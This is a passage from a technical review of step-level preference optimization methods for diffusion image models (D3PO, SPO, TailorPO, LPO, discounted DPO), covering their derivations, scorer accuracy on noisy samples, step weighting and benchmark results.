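| Input to the scorer | Predicted clean image and noise level | Predicted clean image | Noisy sample and noise level |
| Steps trained | Noise levels up to 750 of 1,000 | 5 of the 20 | All 20 |

### The direction of the update

Ren and colleagues worked out how a single comparison moves the model. Making a Gaussian step more likely pulls its mean towards the sample, and making it less likely pushes the mean away. In D3PO the winner and the loser have different inputs, so two means are involved. If a change in the weights moves both means in about the same way, the update pushes them in the direction

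$$(x^w_{t-1} - x^l_{t-1}) + \big(\mu_\theta(x^l_t) - \mu_\theta(x^w_t)\big).$$

When two candidates are drawn from the same noisy input, their means are equal. The difference between the means, which would otherwise point towards the loser, is therefore zero. This leaves only the difference between the samples, winner minus loser, which points towards the winner.

Suppose the mean is 2.0 for the winner's input and 1.0 for the loser's, and the samples drawn are 2.1 and 1.3. The winner's sample is higher by 0.8, but its mean is higher by 1.0, so the update pushes the mean away from the winner, by an amount proportional to 0.8 − 1.0 = −0.2. If both candidates had come from the winner's input, at 2.1 and 1.7, their means would have been equal and the push would have been towards the winner, proportional to 2.1 − 1.7 = +0.4.

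Ren and colleagues conclude that the extra term significantly weakens training. But the term also usefully removes the winner's lead of 1.0 from before the step, which the step did not produce. Each sample is its mean plus a random draw, so the whole expression equals the winner's draw minus the loser's, here 0.1 − 0.3. The underlying problem is that the label depends on the earlier lead and all the later steps as well as on these two draws. With a shared input there is no earlier lead, and a step-level score compares the draws themselves.

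Ren and colleagues tested the parts of TailorPO separately by training Stable Diffusion 1.5 towards a higher aesthetic score:

| Version | Aesthetic score | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.79 | 0.65 |
| Step-level ranking, different inputs | 6.40 | 0.98 |
| Step-level ranking, shared input | 6.69 | 1.16 |
| The same with gradient guidance | 6.78 | 1.25 |

In the main comparison, D3PO reached 6.46 with copied labels. Ranking each step separately therefore gave no visible gain over D3PO unless the candidates also shared an input, although the two experiments used different random seeds.

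### Scoring a noisy sample

Ordinary scorers are trained on clean images and can fail on noisy ones. Liang and colleagues tried PickScore, a scorer trained on human comparisons, without adapting it to noisy images. The diffusion model they trained with it had a PickScore of 20.28, down from 20.53 before this training.

SPO's scorer starts as a copy of PickScore with an added input for the noise level. It is trained on the human comparisons in Pick-a-Pic, a public collection of more than 580,000 image pairs. For each pair, Liang and colleagues pick a random noise level, add the same noise to both images, and fit the scorer to the original human label. To keep the inputs close to what PickScore already handles, they convert each noisy image into a predicted clean image before scoring it. Diffusion models trained with this scorer reached a PickScore of 21.43, compared with 21.19 when the scorer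 lacked the noise-level input.

TailorPO trains no new scorer. It applies an existing one to the predicted clean image:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x_0, c)\mid x_t, c\big] \approx r\big(\hat{x}_0(x_t), c\big), \qquad \hat{x}_0(x_t) = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}.$$

For a perfectly trained denoiser, $\hat{x}_0$ is the average of all the clean images that could lie behind $x_t$. TailorPO therefore replaces the average score of those images with the score of their average. The error is called the Jensen gap:

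$$J(x_t) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x_0, c)\mid x_t, c\big] - r\big(\mathbb{E}[x_0\mid x_t, c], c\big).$$

The approximation can favour candidates whose outcome is already settled. Suppose a noisy sample could become a picture with a cat on the left or one with a cat on the right, and each would score 6. The average of the two pictures is a double exposure that might score only 4, which is 2 below the expected score. A candidate certain to score 5 would then win the comparison, although its expected score is lower.

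Ren and colleagues support the approximation with a bound from earlier work on reconstructing images from noisy measurements:

$$J \le \frac{d}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma^2}\,e^{-1/(2\sigma^2)}\,\|\nabla r\|\,m_1, \qquad m_1 = \mathbb{E}\big[\|x_0 - \hat{x}_0\| \mid x_t, c\big].$$

Here $d$ is the number of dimensions, $\|\nabla r\|$ is the steepest slope of the scorer and $\sigma$ is the noise in the measurement. According to the paper, the gap can approach zero as $\sigma$ grows. But adding noise with an average of zero to a score doesn't change the expected gap. A scorer has no measurement noise, and as $\sigma$ approaches zero the formula gives a bound of zero, which the cat example contradicts. The bound therefore offers no assurance for scorers. The gap does have a simpler bound, since it never exceeds $\|\nabla r\|\,m_1$. This bound shrinks as denoising proceeds, because less remains undecided.

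Direct measurements are more informative. Ren and colleagues took 100 noisy samples at each of four steps, completed each sample 100 times, and compared the average score with the estimate. Step numbers decrease towards the finished image.

| Average relative error before training | Step 12 | Step 8 | Step 4 | Step 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic score | 5.5% | 3.8% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Compressibility | 22.6% | 12.6% | 3.9% | 0.7% |

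After training on 40,000 samples, the error in the aesthetic score at step 12 was 13.3 per cent. TailorPO also trains at steps 20 and 16, where the noise is stronger, but the test did not cover those steps. An error of 5.5 per cent is about 0.3 points on the aesthetic scale, which may exceed the difference between two candidates from the same sample. Ren and colleagues correctly reply that training only needs to rank the two candidates correctly, and errors common to both would cancel. But the test measured errors in the scores, not how often the ranking was correct.

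Stable Diffusion denoises a compressed version of the image, called a latent, and a separate decoder turns the finished latent into pixels. SPO and TailorPO have to run the denoiser, the decoder and then the scorer for every candidate. LPO scores the noisy latent directly, without converting it to a clean image. It builds its scorer from a diffusion model's denoising network and text encoder, which already accept noisy latents, noise levels and prompts. The scorer averages the network's internal features over the image, compares the result with the text features, and learns from noised Pick-a-Pic pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss.

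The features initially had too little connection to the prompt, so LPO amplifies the difference between features computed with the prompt and those computed with an empty one. This raised the trained model's GenEval score for matching the prompt from 46.60 to 48.39 per cent but lowered its aesthetic score from 6.053 to 5.945.

The version of LPO's scorer built from Stable Diffusion 1.5 matched 65.5 per cent of human choices on finished images, against 71.9 per cent for PickScore. Adding a little noise to the images raised its score to 67.2 per cent. Its better training results most plausibly come from how it handles noise, since its accuracy on finished images cannot explain them.

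A latent scorer works only for models that share its image encoder. The scorer built from Stable Diffusion 1.5 raised the GenEval score of version 2.1, which uses the same encoder, from 48.59 to 56.01 per cent. The same scorer lowered the score of SDXL, which has a different encoder, from 49.40 to 40.85 per cent.

### Does a preference survive added noise?

SPO and LPO still copy preference labels when they train their scorers, although they no longer copy them along the denoising trajectory. A person chooses between two finished images, and the scorer learns to score the noised winner above the noised loser. Both methods therefore assume that adding equal amounts of noise to two images doesn't change which one is preferred.

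The LPO paper explains how this can fail. An image might win because of its fine detail even though it matches the prompt less well than its rival. Heavy noise hides the detail, so the noised loser is then the better candidate. The paper uses automatic scorers to measure how often criteria conflict in this way in the Pick-a-Pic pairs. Nearly half of the winners had a lower aesthetic score than the loser. Around 40 per cent had a lower CLIP score, which measures how well the image matches the text, and a similar share had a lower VQAScore, which also measures this. More than 70 per cent were worse on either the aesthetic or the CLIP score.

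These figures overstate the problem if we read them as a count of real trade-offs. The aesthetic scorer agreed with only 54 per cent of human choices in a separate part of Pick-a-Pic, so it would rank many winners below losers even if people never traded beauty for accuracy. If two unrelated scorers disagreed with people 46 and 40 per cent of the time, 68 per cent of winners would score below the losers on at least one of them. The test also used only clean images, so it shows that verdicts on these measures are often mixed, but not how often noise reverses them.

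The developers responded by filtering the data. They kept a pair only if the winner was at least as good as the loser on CLIP score and VQAScore and no more than 0.5 points worse on the aesthetic score. This reduced 511,840 pairs to 168,539. They also tried a stricter and a looser limit on the aesthetic score:

| Permitted aesthetic deficit of the winner | Pairs kept | Aesthetic score after training | GenEval (%) | PickScore |
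|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 511,840 | 5.772 | 45.66 | 21.49 |
| None | 101,573 | 6.390 | 45.77 | 21.61 |
| 0.5 | 168,539 | 5.945 | 48.39 | 21.69 |
| 1.0 | 201,885 | 5.750 | 48.62 | 21.47 |

The filter mainly determines which image qualities the model learns to produce. Allowing no aesthetic deficit produced the most attractive images, while the looser limits improved the match to the prompt. The gain in PickScore was small. Filtering also means the labels no longer reflect only human preferences, because a person's choice can be discarded based on three automatic scores.

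The unfiltered scorer worked fairly well. One reason to expect this is that a scorer trained on noised pairs learns how likely an image is to have won, given what is still visible. If noise hides the detail that decided a verdict, that label looks random and moves the estimate towards an even split. With enough data, the scorer becomes less certain at high noise but still favours the images that usually win. However, its estimate is based on the images in Pick-a-Pic, which came from several generators, and the model being trained might finish the same noisy sample differently.

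*Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) builds this uncertainty into the scorer. It uses the Thurstone model, a relative of Bradley-Terry that includes a normally distributed error in each judgement, and makes the size of that error depend on the noise level. The scorer can therefore assign less confidence to its preference within a heavily noised pair than within a clean one. In tests on images, the paper reports substantially better results than earlier scorers built from diffusion models, and results competitive with large vision-language models using much less computation.

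*Consistent Noisy Latent Rewards for Trajectory Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* points out that if we score trajectories at a single noise level, their ranking can depend on which level we choose. This is a problem for any method that judges a whole trajectory by one intermediate score. SPO, TailorPO and LPO are less affected because they make a new comparison at every trained step.

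### Continuing from a random candidate or from the winner

After each update, SPO continues from a randomly chosen candidate, while TailorPO continues from the winner. Choosing the winner seems natural, since it leads towards better images, but Liang and colleagues found that it ruined training:

| Next step starts from | PickScore | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|
| Winner | 17.87 | 3.963 |
| Loser | 19.36 | 5.338 |
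| Random candidate | 21.43 | 5.887 |
| For comparison: untrained model | 20.53 | 5.365 |

They explain that always choosing the winner or always choosing the loser biases training towards one kind of noisy sample and keeps the model from learning from varied trajectories. The model takes ordinary random steps at generation time, so it needs training on the samples those steps produce.

TailorPO nevertheless improved its model while continuing from the winner. Ren and colleagues did not test the alternatives, but their selection is much milder than SPO's. SPO picks from four samples at about 15 of the 20 steps, while TailorPO picks from two at 5 steps. The best of four normally distributed draws is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of two is 0.56 above. If every step contributed equally and independently to the score, always continuing from SPO's winner would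 lead to samples about 3.5 standard deviations better than usual. TailorPO's would be about 0.6 better, well within the range the model normally produces. This rough calculation could explain the conflict, but confirming it would take an experiment that varied only the number of selections.

### When the candidates are nearly identical

Two candidates drawn from the same noisy sample differ only by the noise added in a single step. That noise shrinks towards the end of denoising, so the candidates become harder to rank just as the scorer becomes more reliable. The loss makes this worse because it uses only which candidate scored higher, so a negligible difference in score produces the same label as a large one.

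Drawing more candidates widens the gap between best and worst. Among pools of two, four and eight, SPO got its best PickScore and aesthetic score with four, but its best HPSv2 and ImageReward scores with eight. Liang and colleagues suggest that the worst candidate in a large pool is so poor that the model learns little from being pushed away from it. Training on the best and worst of four gave a PickScore of 21.43, compared with 21.21 for two candidates picked at random and ranked by the scorer.

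For SDXL, a larger and stronger model, the candidates were too similar even with a pool of four, so Liang and colleagues denoised each candidate for several more steps before scoring it. With four steps in total, PickScore rose from 22.85 to 23.06 and ImageReward from 1.007 to 1.080, while the aesthetic score hardly changed. Five or six steps did not improve the results further overall.

Longer segments bring back part of the credit assignment problem. Both segments start from the same $x_t$, so the partition terms still cancel if we sum the log-ratios over each segment. The label then constrains only the sum, as it does for complete trajectories. Training on each inner step separately would apply the same label to steps with different inputs.

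TailorPO offers gradient guidance, which changes the winner itself. If the scorer is differentiable, we can calculate which small change to the noisy sample would raise its score, and move the sample in that direction:

$$x^+_{t-1} = x^w_{t-1} - \eta_t\,\nabla_{x^w_{t-1}}\big(r_{\text{high}} - r_t(c, x^w_{t-1})\big)^2.$$

Here $r_t$ is the estimated score of the noisy sample, $r_{\text{high}}$ is a target slightly above it, and $\eta_t$ sets the size of the change. The method keeps the altered sample only if its score has risen. In a test on 100 samples per step, the change raised the score for 83 per cent of samples at the noisiest step and 97 to 99 per cent at the others.

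The altered winner is no longer a random draw from the model, and the change follows the scorer's gradient directly, so any flaws in the scorer affect it. With strong guidance ($\eta_t = 0.5$), the aesthetic score reached 7.07, but ImageReward and HPSv2 were close to their untrained levels. Ren and colleagues chose $\eta_t$ values from 0.1 at the noisiest step to 0.2 at the cleanest.

LPO discards pairs that are too close. It converts the highest and lowest scores into two probabilities that add up to one, and trains on the pair only if they differ by more than a threshold. A fixed threshold would reject too many pairs at late steps, so LPO ties the threshold to the step's noise:

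$$\text{threshold}_t = h_{\min} + \frac{\sigma_t - \sigma_{\min}}{\sigma_{\max} - \sigma_{\min}}\,(h_{\max} - h_{\min}).$$

For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the threshold ranges from 0.35 at the least noisy step to 0.5 at the noisiest. The scorer must therefore give the winner at least a 67.5 per cent chance of being the better candidate at the least noisy step, and at least 75 per cent at the noisiest. PickScore was 21.69 with this range and 21.57 with the best fixed threshold, 0.5. The varying threshold also admitted many more pairs, especially at intermediate steps. It gives late steps more training data but accepts less certain labels there.

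### Results and training cost

Ren and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 10,000 samples, using prompts that named common animals, and repeated the training for each of several scorers. Each column shows the resulting images' average score from one scorer.

| Method | Aesthetic score | PickScore | ImageReward | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 5.79 | 20.20 | 0.65 | 27.51 |
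| DDPO | 6.57 | 20.24 | 0.99 | 28.00 |
| D3PO | 6.46 | 20.40 | 0.95 | 27.80 |
| SPO | 5.89 | 20.38 | 0.95 | 27.88 |
| TailorPO | 6.66 | 20.34 | 1.20 | 28.37 |
| TailorPO with guidance | 6.96 | 20.68 | 1.26 | 28.03 |

TailorPO beat D3PO on three of the four scorers. Without guidance, it did slightly worse on PickScore, which fits Liang and colleagues' finding that unadapted PickScore is unreliable on intermediate samples. SPO was designed around its own scorer rather than the one used in each test, so its comparison with TailorPO is uneven.

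In a ten-person study, participants also preferred TailorPO's images to those of the other methods. Training on animals raised the aesthetic score on 500 more complex prompts to 6.26, compared with 5.69 for the untrained model. Training towards one scorer did not always improve the results on others, and training towards HPSv2 with guidance reduced the aesthetic score from 5.79 to 5.45. When the goal was a small file size, TailorPO learned to produce blank backgrounds, as did DDPO and D3PO.

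The comparison of LPO with SPO and Diffusion-DPO used 500 Pick-a-Pic prompts, with separate prompts for GenEval. The training times are for A100 GPUs and include training the scorer.

| Starting model | Method | PickScore | Aesthetic score | GenEval (%) | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Untrained | 20.56 | 5.468 | 42.56 | – |
| | Diffusion-DPO | 20.99 | 5.595 | 43.79 | 240 |
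| | SPO | 21.22 | 5.927 | 40.46 | 80 |
| | LPO | 21.69 | 5.945 | 48.39 | 23 |
| SDXL | Untrained | 21.65 | 5.920 | 49.40 | – |
| | Diffusion-DPO | 22.22 | 5.939 | 57.78 | 2,560 |
| | SPO | 22.70 | 6.343 | 50.52 | 234 |
| | LPO | 22.86 | 6.360 | 59.27 | 92 |

LPO was best on every measure and trained fastest. *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* reports a speed-up of 2.5 to 28 times. Liang and colleagues report even higher compute use for Diffusion-DPO, at 384 and 4,800 GPU hours. In LPO's user study, five expert evaluators judged images for 200 prompts and also favoured LPO, although its lead in matching the prompt was smaller than its lead on GenEval.

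SPO and LPO have nearly the same aesthetic scores but differ widely on GenEval. One likely reason is that SPO does not train on the noisiest steps, which largely determine layout. Liang and colleagues left those steps out because their scorer fails there. Training on all noise levels reduced PickScore to 19.77, below the untrained model. LPO's scorer works at those levels, and training only on noise levels from 750 to 950 raised GenEval to 48.28 per cent, almost the full gain. When the same scorer was used only on levels from 0 to 700, GenEval reached 44.93 per cent.

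Under its first title, the SPO paper presented the method as a general way to match preferences to the work of each denoising step. The revised version has the narrower aim of improving aesthetics. Candidates from one noisy sample usually share a layout, so a scorer trained on general preferences can compare only their details. Liang and colleagues argue that this lets them extract aesthetic judgements from general labels without collecting new ones. They acknowledge that SPO does little to improve how well images match their prompts.

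Their own user study supports the narrower aim. Ten people compared SDXL images from SPO and Diffusion-DPO for 300 prompts, as Liang and colleagues report:

| Question | SPO preferred | Draw | Diffusion-DPO preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual appeal | 58.3% | 19.2% | 22.5% |
| General preference | 52.8% | 20.1% | 27.1% |
| Match to the prompt | 33.7% | 41.9% | 24.4% |

SPO's lead was largest on visual appeal and smallest on how well images matched the prompt. On GenEval, SPO raised SDXL's score from 53.43 to 55.20 per cent, while Diffusion-DPO reached 59.58 per cent. Liang and colleagues used different generation settings for GenEval from those used by LPO's developers.

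## Deciding how much each step should count

SPO does not train on the noisiest steps, so their weight is effectively zero. D3PO and Diffusion-DPO weight all steps equally. The weight can also change gradually along the trajectory, but researchers disagree about which end should count more. Some methods improve when they emphasise the early steps, while an analysis of SPO concludes that it neglects the late ones.

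### A discount on later steps

Reinforcement learning often multiplies a reward that arrives $k$ steps in the future by $\gamma^k$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Yang, Chen and Zhou (2024), in *A Dense Reward View on Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion with Preference*, use this device to emphasise the early denoising steps. They assume that every step earns a hidden reward between 0 and 1, and that a person judges an image by the discounted sum:

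$$e(x_{0:T}) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{T-t}\,r(x_t, x_{t-1}).$$

The noisiest step has weight 1, the next has weight $\gamma$, and so on. The rationale is that people first check whether an image has the right shapes and matches the prompt, and look at the details only if it does. This approach needs the hidden rewards because, if only the finished image earned a reward, discounting would multiply every image's score by the same constant and favour no step over another.

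The derivation then follows DPO, one step at a time. From each noisy sample, the model should choose the next step to maximise its expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x_t, x_{t-1}) = \beta\log\frac{p^*(x_{t-1}\mid x_t, c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t, c)} + \beta\log Z(x_t).$$

Let $\Delta_t$ again be the log-ratio of the winner's step minus that of the loser's step. Putting the discounted sums into the Bradley-Terry model and leaving out the partition terms gives the loss

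$$\mathcal{L}_\gamma = -\log\operatorname{sigmoid}\Big(\beta\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{T-t}\Delta_t\Big).$$

With a discount of $\gamma = 1$, this is DPO on two whole trajectories. Contrastive preference learning also allows a discount in its formula, but Yang, Chen and Zhou point out that its experiments set the discount to 1.

The log-ratio has a narrower meaning here than in the identity with $A^*$. Each step is optimised for its own reward, without accounting for later steps, whereas $A^*$ includes everything that follows. The hidden reward of a step must therefore already reflect its long-term effect on the image.

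### Ordering the partition terms

Two trajectories pass through different noisy samples, so their partition terms do not cancel. Yang, Chen and Zhou argue that dropping them is safe because the winner's discounted sum of $\log Z$ is at least as large as the loser's. The sigmoid without these terms is then a lower bound on the true preference probability, and training raises that bound.

They justify the ordering with reward shaping, which adds a bonus $\Phi(x_t)$ to every step available from $x_t$:

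1. The bonus is the same for all next steps from $x_t$, so the optimal model $p^*$ does not change. But $\log Z(x_t)$ rises by $\Phi(x_t)/\beta$.
2. Without the bonus, $\log Z(x_t)$ lies between 0 and $(\beta+1)/\beta^2$, because the rewards lie between 0 and 1.
3. If the winner's samples receive sufficiently larger bonuses than the loser's, the winner's sum must be the larger one. It is enough that

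$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{T-t}\big[\Phi(x^w_t) - \Phi(x^l_t)\big] \ge \frac{\beta+1}{\beta}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{T-t}.$$

The second step uses the inequality $e^u \le 1 + u + u^2$, which holds for $u$ up to about 1.79. Here $u$ is $r/\beta$, so the theorem requires $\beta \ge 0.56$. This condition is unnecessary because a reward of at most 1 means that $\log Z$ cannot exceed $1/\beta$, which is a tighter limit and holds for every positive $\beta$.

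A more serious weakness is that the bonus changes the preferences that the rewards predict, because each trajectory's score now includes its bonuses, even though the optimal model stays the same. In the main experiment, $\beta$ was about 1.26 once we remove a normalising constant from the reported value of 12.5. With 50 steps and $\gamma = 0.9$, the bonuses have to widen the gap between winner and loser by about 18. The Bradley-Terry model would then give every label a probability close to 1, whatever odds the original rewards implied. The lower bound holds for these altered preferences but does not carry over to the original ones.

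The winner's sum may often be larger even without a bonus, because better images tend to come from more promising noisy samples. But in that case, dropping the terms credits each step with the lead that earlier steps built up, as D3PO does.

The paper also claims that the gradient has a safeguard that makes steps change less if they have low probability under the reference model. This claim rests on a calculus error, because the reference probability is a constant inside a logarithm and disappears when we differentiate.

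### How few steps dominate

The weights fall quickly. For a trajectory of 50 steps, each value of $\gamma$ divides the total weight as follows:

| $\gamma$ | First step | First 10 steps | Last 10 steps | Early steps needed for half the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 20.0% | 89.3% | 0.01% | 4 |
| 0.9 | 10.1% | 65.5% | 1.0% | 7 |
| 0.95 | 5.4% | 43.5% | 5.6% | 13 |
| 0.99 | 2.5% | 24.2% | 16.2% | 22 |
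| 1 | 2.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 25 |

At $\gamma = 0.9$, the value used in the main experiments, the first step counts about 175 times as much as the last. The effect of $\gamma$ depends on the number of steps. A 20-step sampler would need a $\gamma$ of about 0.77 for a similar emphasis. Applying 0.9 to each of 1,000 noise levels would put 65 per cent of the weight on the noisiest ten.

In practice, training picks steps at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights, instead of computing the whole sum. Yang, Chen and Zhou used three steps per update when they trained on a single prompt and one step when they trained on many. With one step, the sum inside the sigmoid has only one term, and the update is the same as D3PO's with its copied label, except that early steps are picked more often.

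Discounting does not correct a wrong label. In the two-branch example, when "A, then 0" loses, discounting concentrates training on the first step, where the copied label is wrong. Discounting can help only if early steps decide most comparisons.

### What discounting achieved

Yang, Chen and Zhou trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on its own 50-step trajectories. They first used single prompts, such as "A green colored rabbit," with preference labels from ImageReward. On these prompts, discounting improved both the ImageReward and aesthetic scores more than equal weights did.

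The larger experiment used prompts from the HPSv2 training set and labels from the HPSv2 scorer. The 100,000 trajectories were collected in ten stages, with new trajectories replacing the old ones at each stage, and the model was tested on 3,200 new prompts.

| Model | HPSv2 | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 27.12 | 5.62 |
| Equal weights ($\gamma = 1$) | 29.04 | 5.94 |
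| Discounted ($\gamma = 0.9$) | 30.09 | 6.31 |

Equal weights alone gave about two thirds of the gain in HPSv2. HPSv2 also supplied the training labels, so the aesthetic score and the human evaluation are more independent tests. People preferred the discounted model's images to the equally weighted model's in 65.1 per cent of comparisons, and to the untrained model's in 76.8 per cent.

The predicted clean images offer some evidence of how discounting works. For the green rabbit, the discounted model's predictions already showed a recognisable rabbit at steps 3 and 5, while the other models' predictions were still largely unrecognisable. Yang, Chen and Zhou suggest that this leaves more steps for refining details.

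Setting $\gamma$ to 0.9 or 0.95 trained the model faster than equal weights and gave better results, and even 0.99 helped. But stronger discounting was not always better. On many prompts, 0.95 finished slightly ahead of 0.9. On the rabbit prompt, 0.8 was fastest during the first fifth of training, but then became less stable and ended below 0.9. With a very small $\gamma$, the model may overfit the first few denoising steps and leave the later ones, which produce details, almost untrained.

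The strength of the KL penalty mattered less. Yang, Chen and Zhou varied it from 7.5 to 20, with the normalising constant included, and the HPSv2 score stayed between 29.79 and 30.09. Every setting beat equal weights by more than the gap between the best and worst settings, so the benefit of discounting is unlikely to be due to a lucky choice of penalty.

### Oversampling on existing images

The same sampling rule did less well with Diffusion-DPO. In *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models*, Kang, Lim and colleagues (2025) trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Pick-a-Pic images with $\gamma = 0.9$. They measured how often each trained model's images scored higher than the untrained model's. The last column averages the win rates from five scorers, three of which are shown here.

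| Change to Diffusion-DPO | HPSv2 | CLIP | Aesthetic score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.04% | 60.96% | 64.36% | 69.38% |
| Early steps sampled more often | 65.56% | 59.28% | 70.44% | 67.82% |
| Reference model updated during training | 80.04% | 63.72% | 76.48% | 76.84% |
| Both | 80.84% | 61.60% | 76.40% | 76.95% |
| Both, with larger multipliers at early steps | 83.84% | 64.56% | 78.04% | 78.83% |

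Sampling early steps more often reduced the average win rate when it was the only change, and made almost no difference when combined with reference updates. Kang and colleagues attribute this to an imbalance in scale. At noisy steps, the trained model and the reference have similar denoising errors, so the loss depends on a small difference, and sampling those steps more often does not make that difference larger.

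Their remedy multiplies the difference by a factor that grows with the noise level:

$$\lambda(t) = 1 + \alpha\,\operatorname{norm}\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{1-\bar\alpha_t}{\bar\alpha_t}}\right).$$

Here $\alpha$ is 1 or 2 and "norm" rescales the values across noise levels. The multiplier also controls how strongly the model is pulled toward the reference, and Kang and colleagues warn that too small a multiplier at late steps can ruin the model. They therefore raise it at early steps instead of lowering it at late ones.

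Two methods that both emphasise early steps can train quite different models, because sampling a step more often and multiplying its term inside the sigmoid have different effects. A step sampled ten times as often receives ten times as many updates, but the sigmoid still flattens at the same gap between winner and loser. A tenfold multiplier inside the sigmoid makes the first updates ten times as large, but they fade at a tenth of that gap.

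The source of the noisy samples may also explain why oversampling early steps worked for Yang, Chen and Zhou, who trained on samples from the model's own trajectories and regularly collected new ones. Diffusion-DPO instead adds noise to images artificially, and at early steps this removes most of what made one image better than the other.

### The noisiest quarter of the steps

LPO's developers trained separate versions on different parts of the trajectory, which tests the importance of early steps without copied labels. *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* reports these results for Stable Diffusion 1.5:

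| Noise levels trained | Steps | Aesthetic score | GenEval (%) | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5.468 | 42.56 | 20.56 |
| 0 to 200 | 5 | 5.434 | 40.11 | 20.46 |
| 250 to 450 | 5 | 5.527 | 43.00 | 20.76 |
| 500 to 700 | 5 | 5.742 | 44.44 | 20.95 |
| 750 to 950 | 5 | 5.853 | 48.28 | 21.54 |
| 0 to 950 | 20 | 5.945 | 48.39 | 21.69 |

Training on only the noisiest five steps produced 98 per cent of the full gain on GenEval, 87 per cent on PickScore and 81 per cent on the aesthetic score. Training on only the cleanest five made all three scores slightly worse than no training. Training on the other 15 steps as well as the noisiest five raised the scores further, especially the aesthetic score.

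SPO's upper limit of 750 excludes most of the range that helped LPO most. The limit reflects the weakness of SPO's scorer, so it is little evidence of how much those steps matter. Discounting with $\gamma = 0.9$ puts nearly three quarters of the weight on the noisiest quarter of the trajectory, which is broadly consistent with LPO's results.

Other methods also concentrate on early steps, where noise is highest. *Diffusion-APO* (2026), a method for video, draws four noise levels from the noisiest fifth of the range for every one from the rest, so each level in that fifth comes up 16 times as often as a level elsewhere. It does this partly for stability, because gradients at low noise are volatile. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) describes three reinforcement learning methods that also emphasise early steps.

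### SPO as gradient guidance

*A Gradient Guidance Perspective on Stepwise Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models* (Tee, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) treats SPO as a form of gradient guidance, the technique that TailorPO applies to its winners. From this analysis, the paper finds that SPO gives too little weight to the later steps and has substantial noise in its gradient estimates.

Comparing two candidates can act as guidance, even though SPO never computes the gradient of the score. Both candidates have the form $\mu + \sigma_t z$, with the same mean $\mu$ and different random draws $z$. The score is roughly linear over the short distance between them, so the winner is the candidate whose draw points further along the score's gradient. As in TailorPO, the loss pushes the mean in the direction of winner minus loser, here $z^w - z^l$. Averaged over many pairs, the components of this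 difference perpendicular to the gradient cancel, so the push follows the gradient.

A single pair gives a very noisy estimate of the gradient's direction. Stable Diffusion 1.5's latent has 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 dimensions. With two candidates, $z^w - z^l$ has an average length of 1.13 along the gradient and about 181 in all the other directions combined. Taking the best and worst of four candidates, as SPO does, increases the average length along the gradient to only 2.06.

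The comparison keeps only the order of the candidates, so the useful part also has the same average length whether the step changes the score a lot or hardly at all. The step's influence on training then depends on the noise schedule and the form of the loss, and may not match the step's importance for the image. Giving every step the same coefficient in the loss does not prevent this mismatch.

Tee and colleagues propose GradSPO, which simplifies the loss and uses the variance of the estimates to reduce their noise. They report that it substantially outperformed leading methods in human preference on both Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, producing more attractive images that matched their prompts better. Because GradSPO makes both changes at once, this result does not show how much the late steps contributed.

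### Whether the findings conflict

The findings about SPO and LPO are compatible, because SPO trains only on noise levels up to 750. Tee and colleagues criticise how SPO balances the steps within that range, and LPO's experiment shows the value of the steps above it. SPO could be giving too little weight to both ends of the trajectory.

How much each step should count also depends on the type of label. A copied label is more reliable for steps that strongly affect the result. If the steps' contributions are independent and normally distributed, the label matches the sign of a step's contribution 68 per cent of the time when the step accounts for 30 per cent of the variance, but only 53 per cent when it accounts for 1 per cent. If early steps have more influence, discounting later steps shifts training towards the more reliable labels. This reason for discounting doesn't apply when each step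 has its own comparison, as in SPO, although the late candidates may still be too similar to rank.

A difference in goals is the most intuitive explanation, but it fits the measurements only partly. Liang and colleagues designed SPO to improve fine visual detail, which comes mostly from the late steps. In LPO, however, the noisiest steps contributed most to both the aesthetic score and the match to the prompt. When Kang and colleagues sampled early steps more often without other changes, the aesthetic win rate rose by 6 percentage points, while the CLIP win rate for prompt match fell slightly. One possible reason is that aesthetic scorers also respond to composition and overall style, which take shape early.

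The best weights probably depend on the goal. In reinforcement learning experiments, *Timestep Weighting* (2026) found that the best weighting differed between rewards for legible text, correct composition and general appeal, although each setting had only one training run. A more controlled test for pairwise methods would change only the weights and keep the scorer, the candidates and the number of updates fixed. LPO's comparison of noise ranges comes closest to this, but its threshold for discarding similar candidates can leave some ranges with more training pairs than others.

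## Computing an advantage for each step during online training

A scorer gives every image a number, but pairwise methods such as D3PO and SPO keep only which of two images scored higher. Online reinforcement learning uses the numbers themselves. In each round the current model generates new images, the scorer rates them, and the update follows a policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat A_t\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t, c)\Big].$$

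Here $\hat A_t$ estimates the advantage of the step from $x_t$ to $x_{t-1}$. Training makes the step more likely when the estimate is positive and less likely when it is negative.

Human preferences affect training only through the scorer, which developers fit to human comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss. The policy gradient then uses its scores as rewards. Some rewards involve no human judgement. The GenEval reward, for example, is 1 if the image contains the objects, counts and colours named in the prompt, and 0 otherwise.

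### One advantage for the whole trajectory

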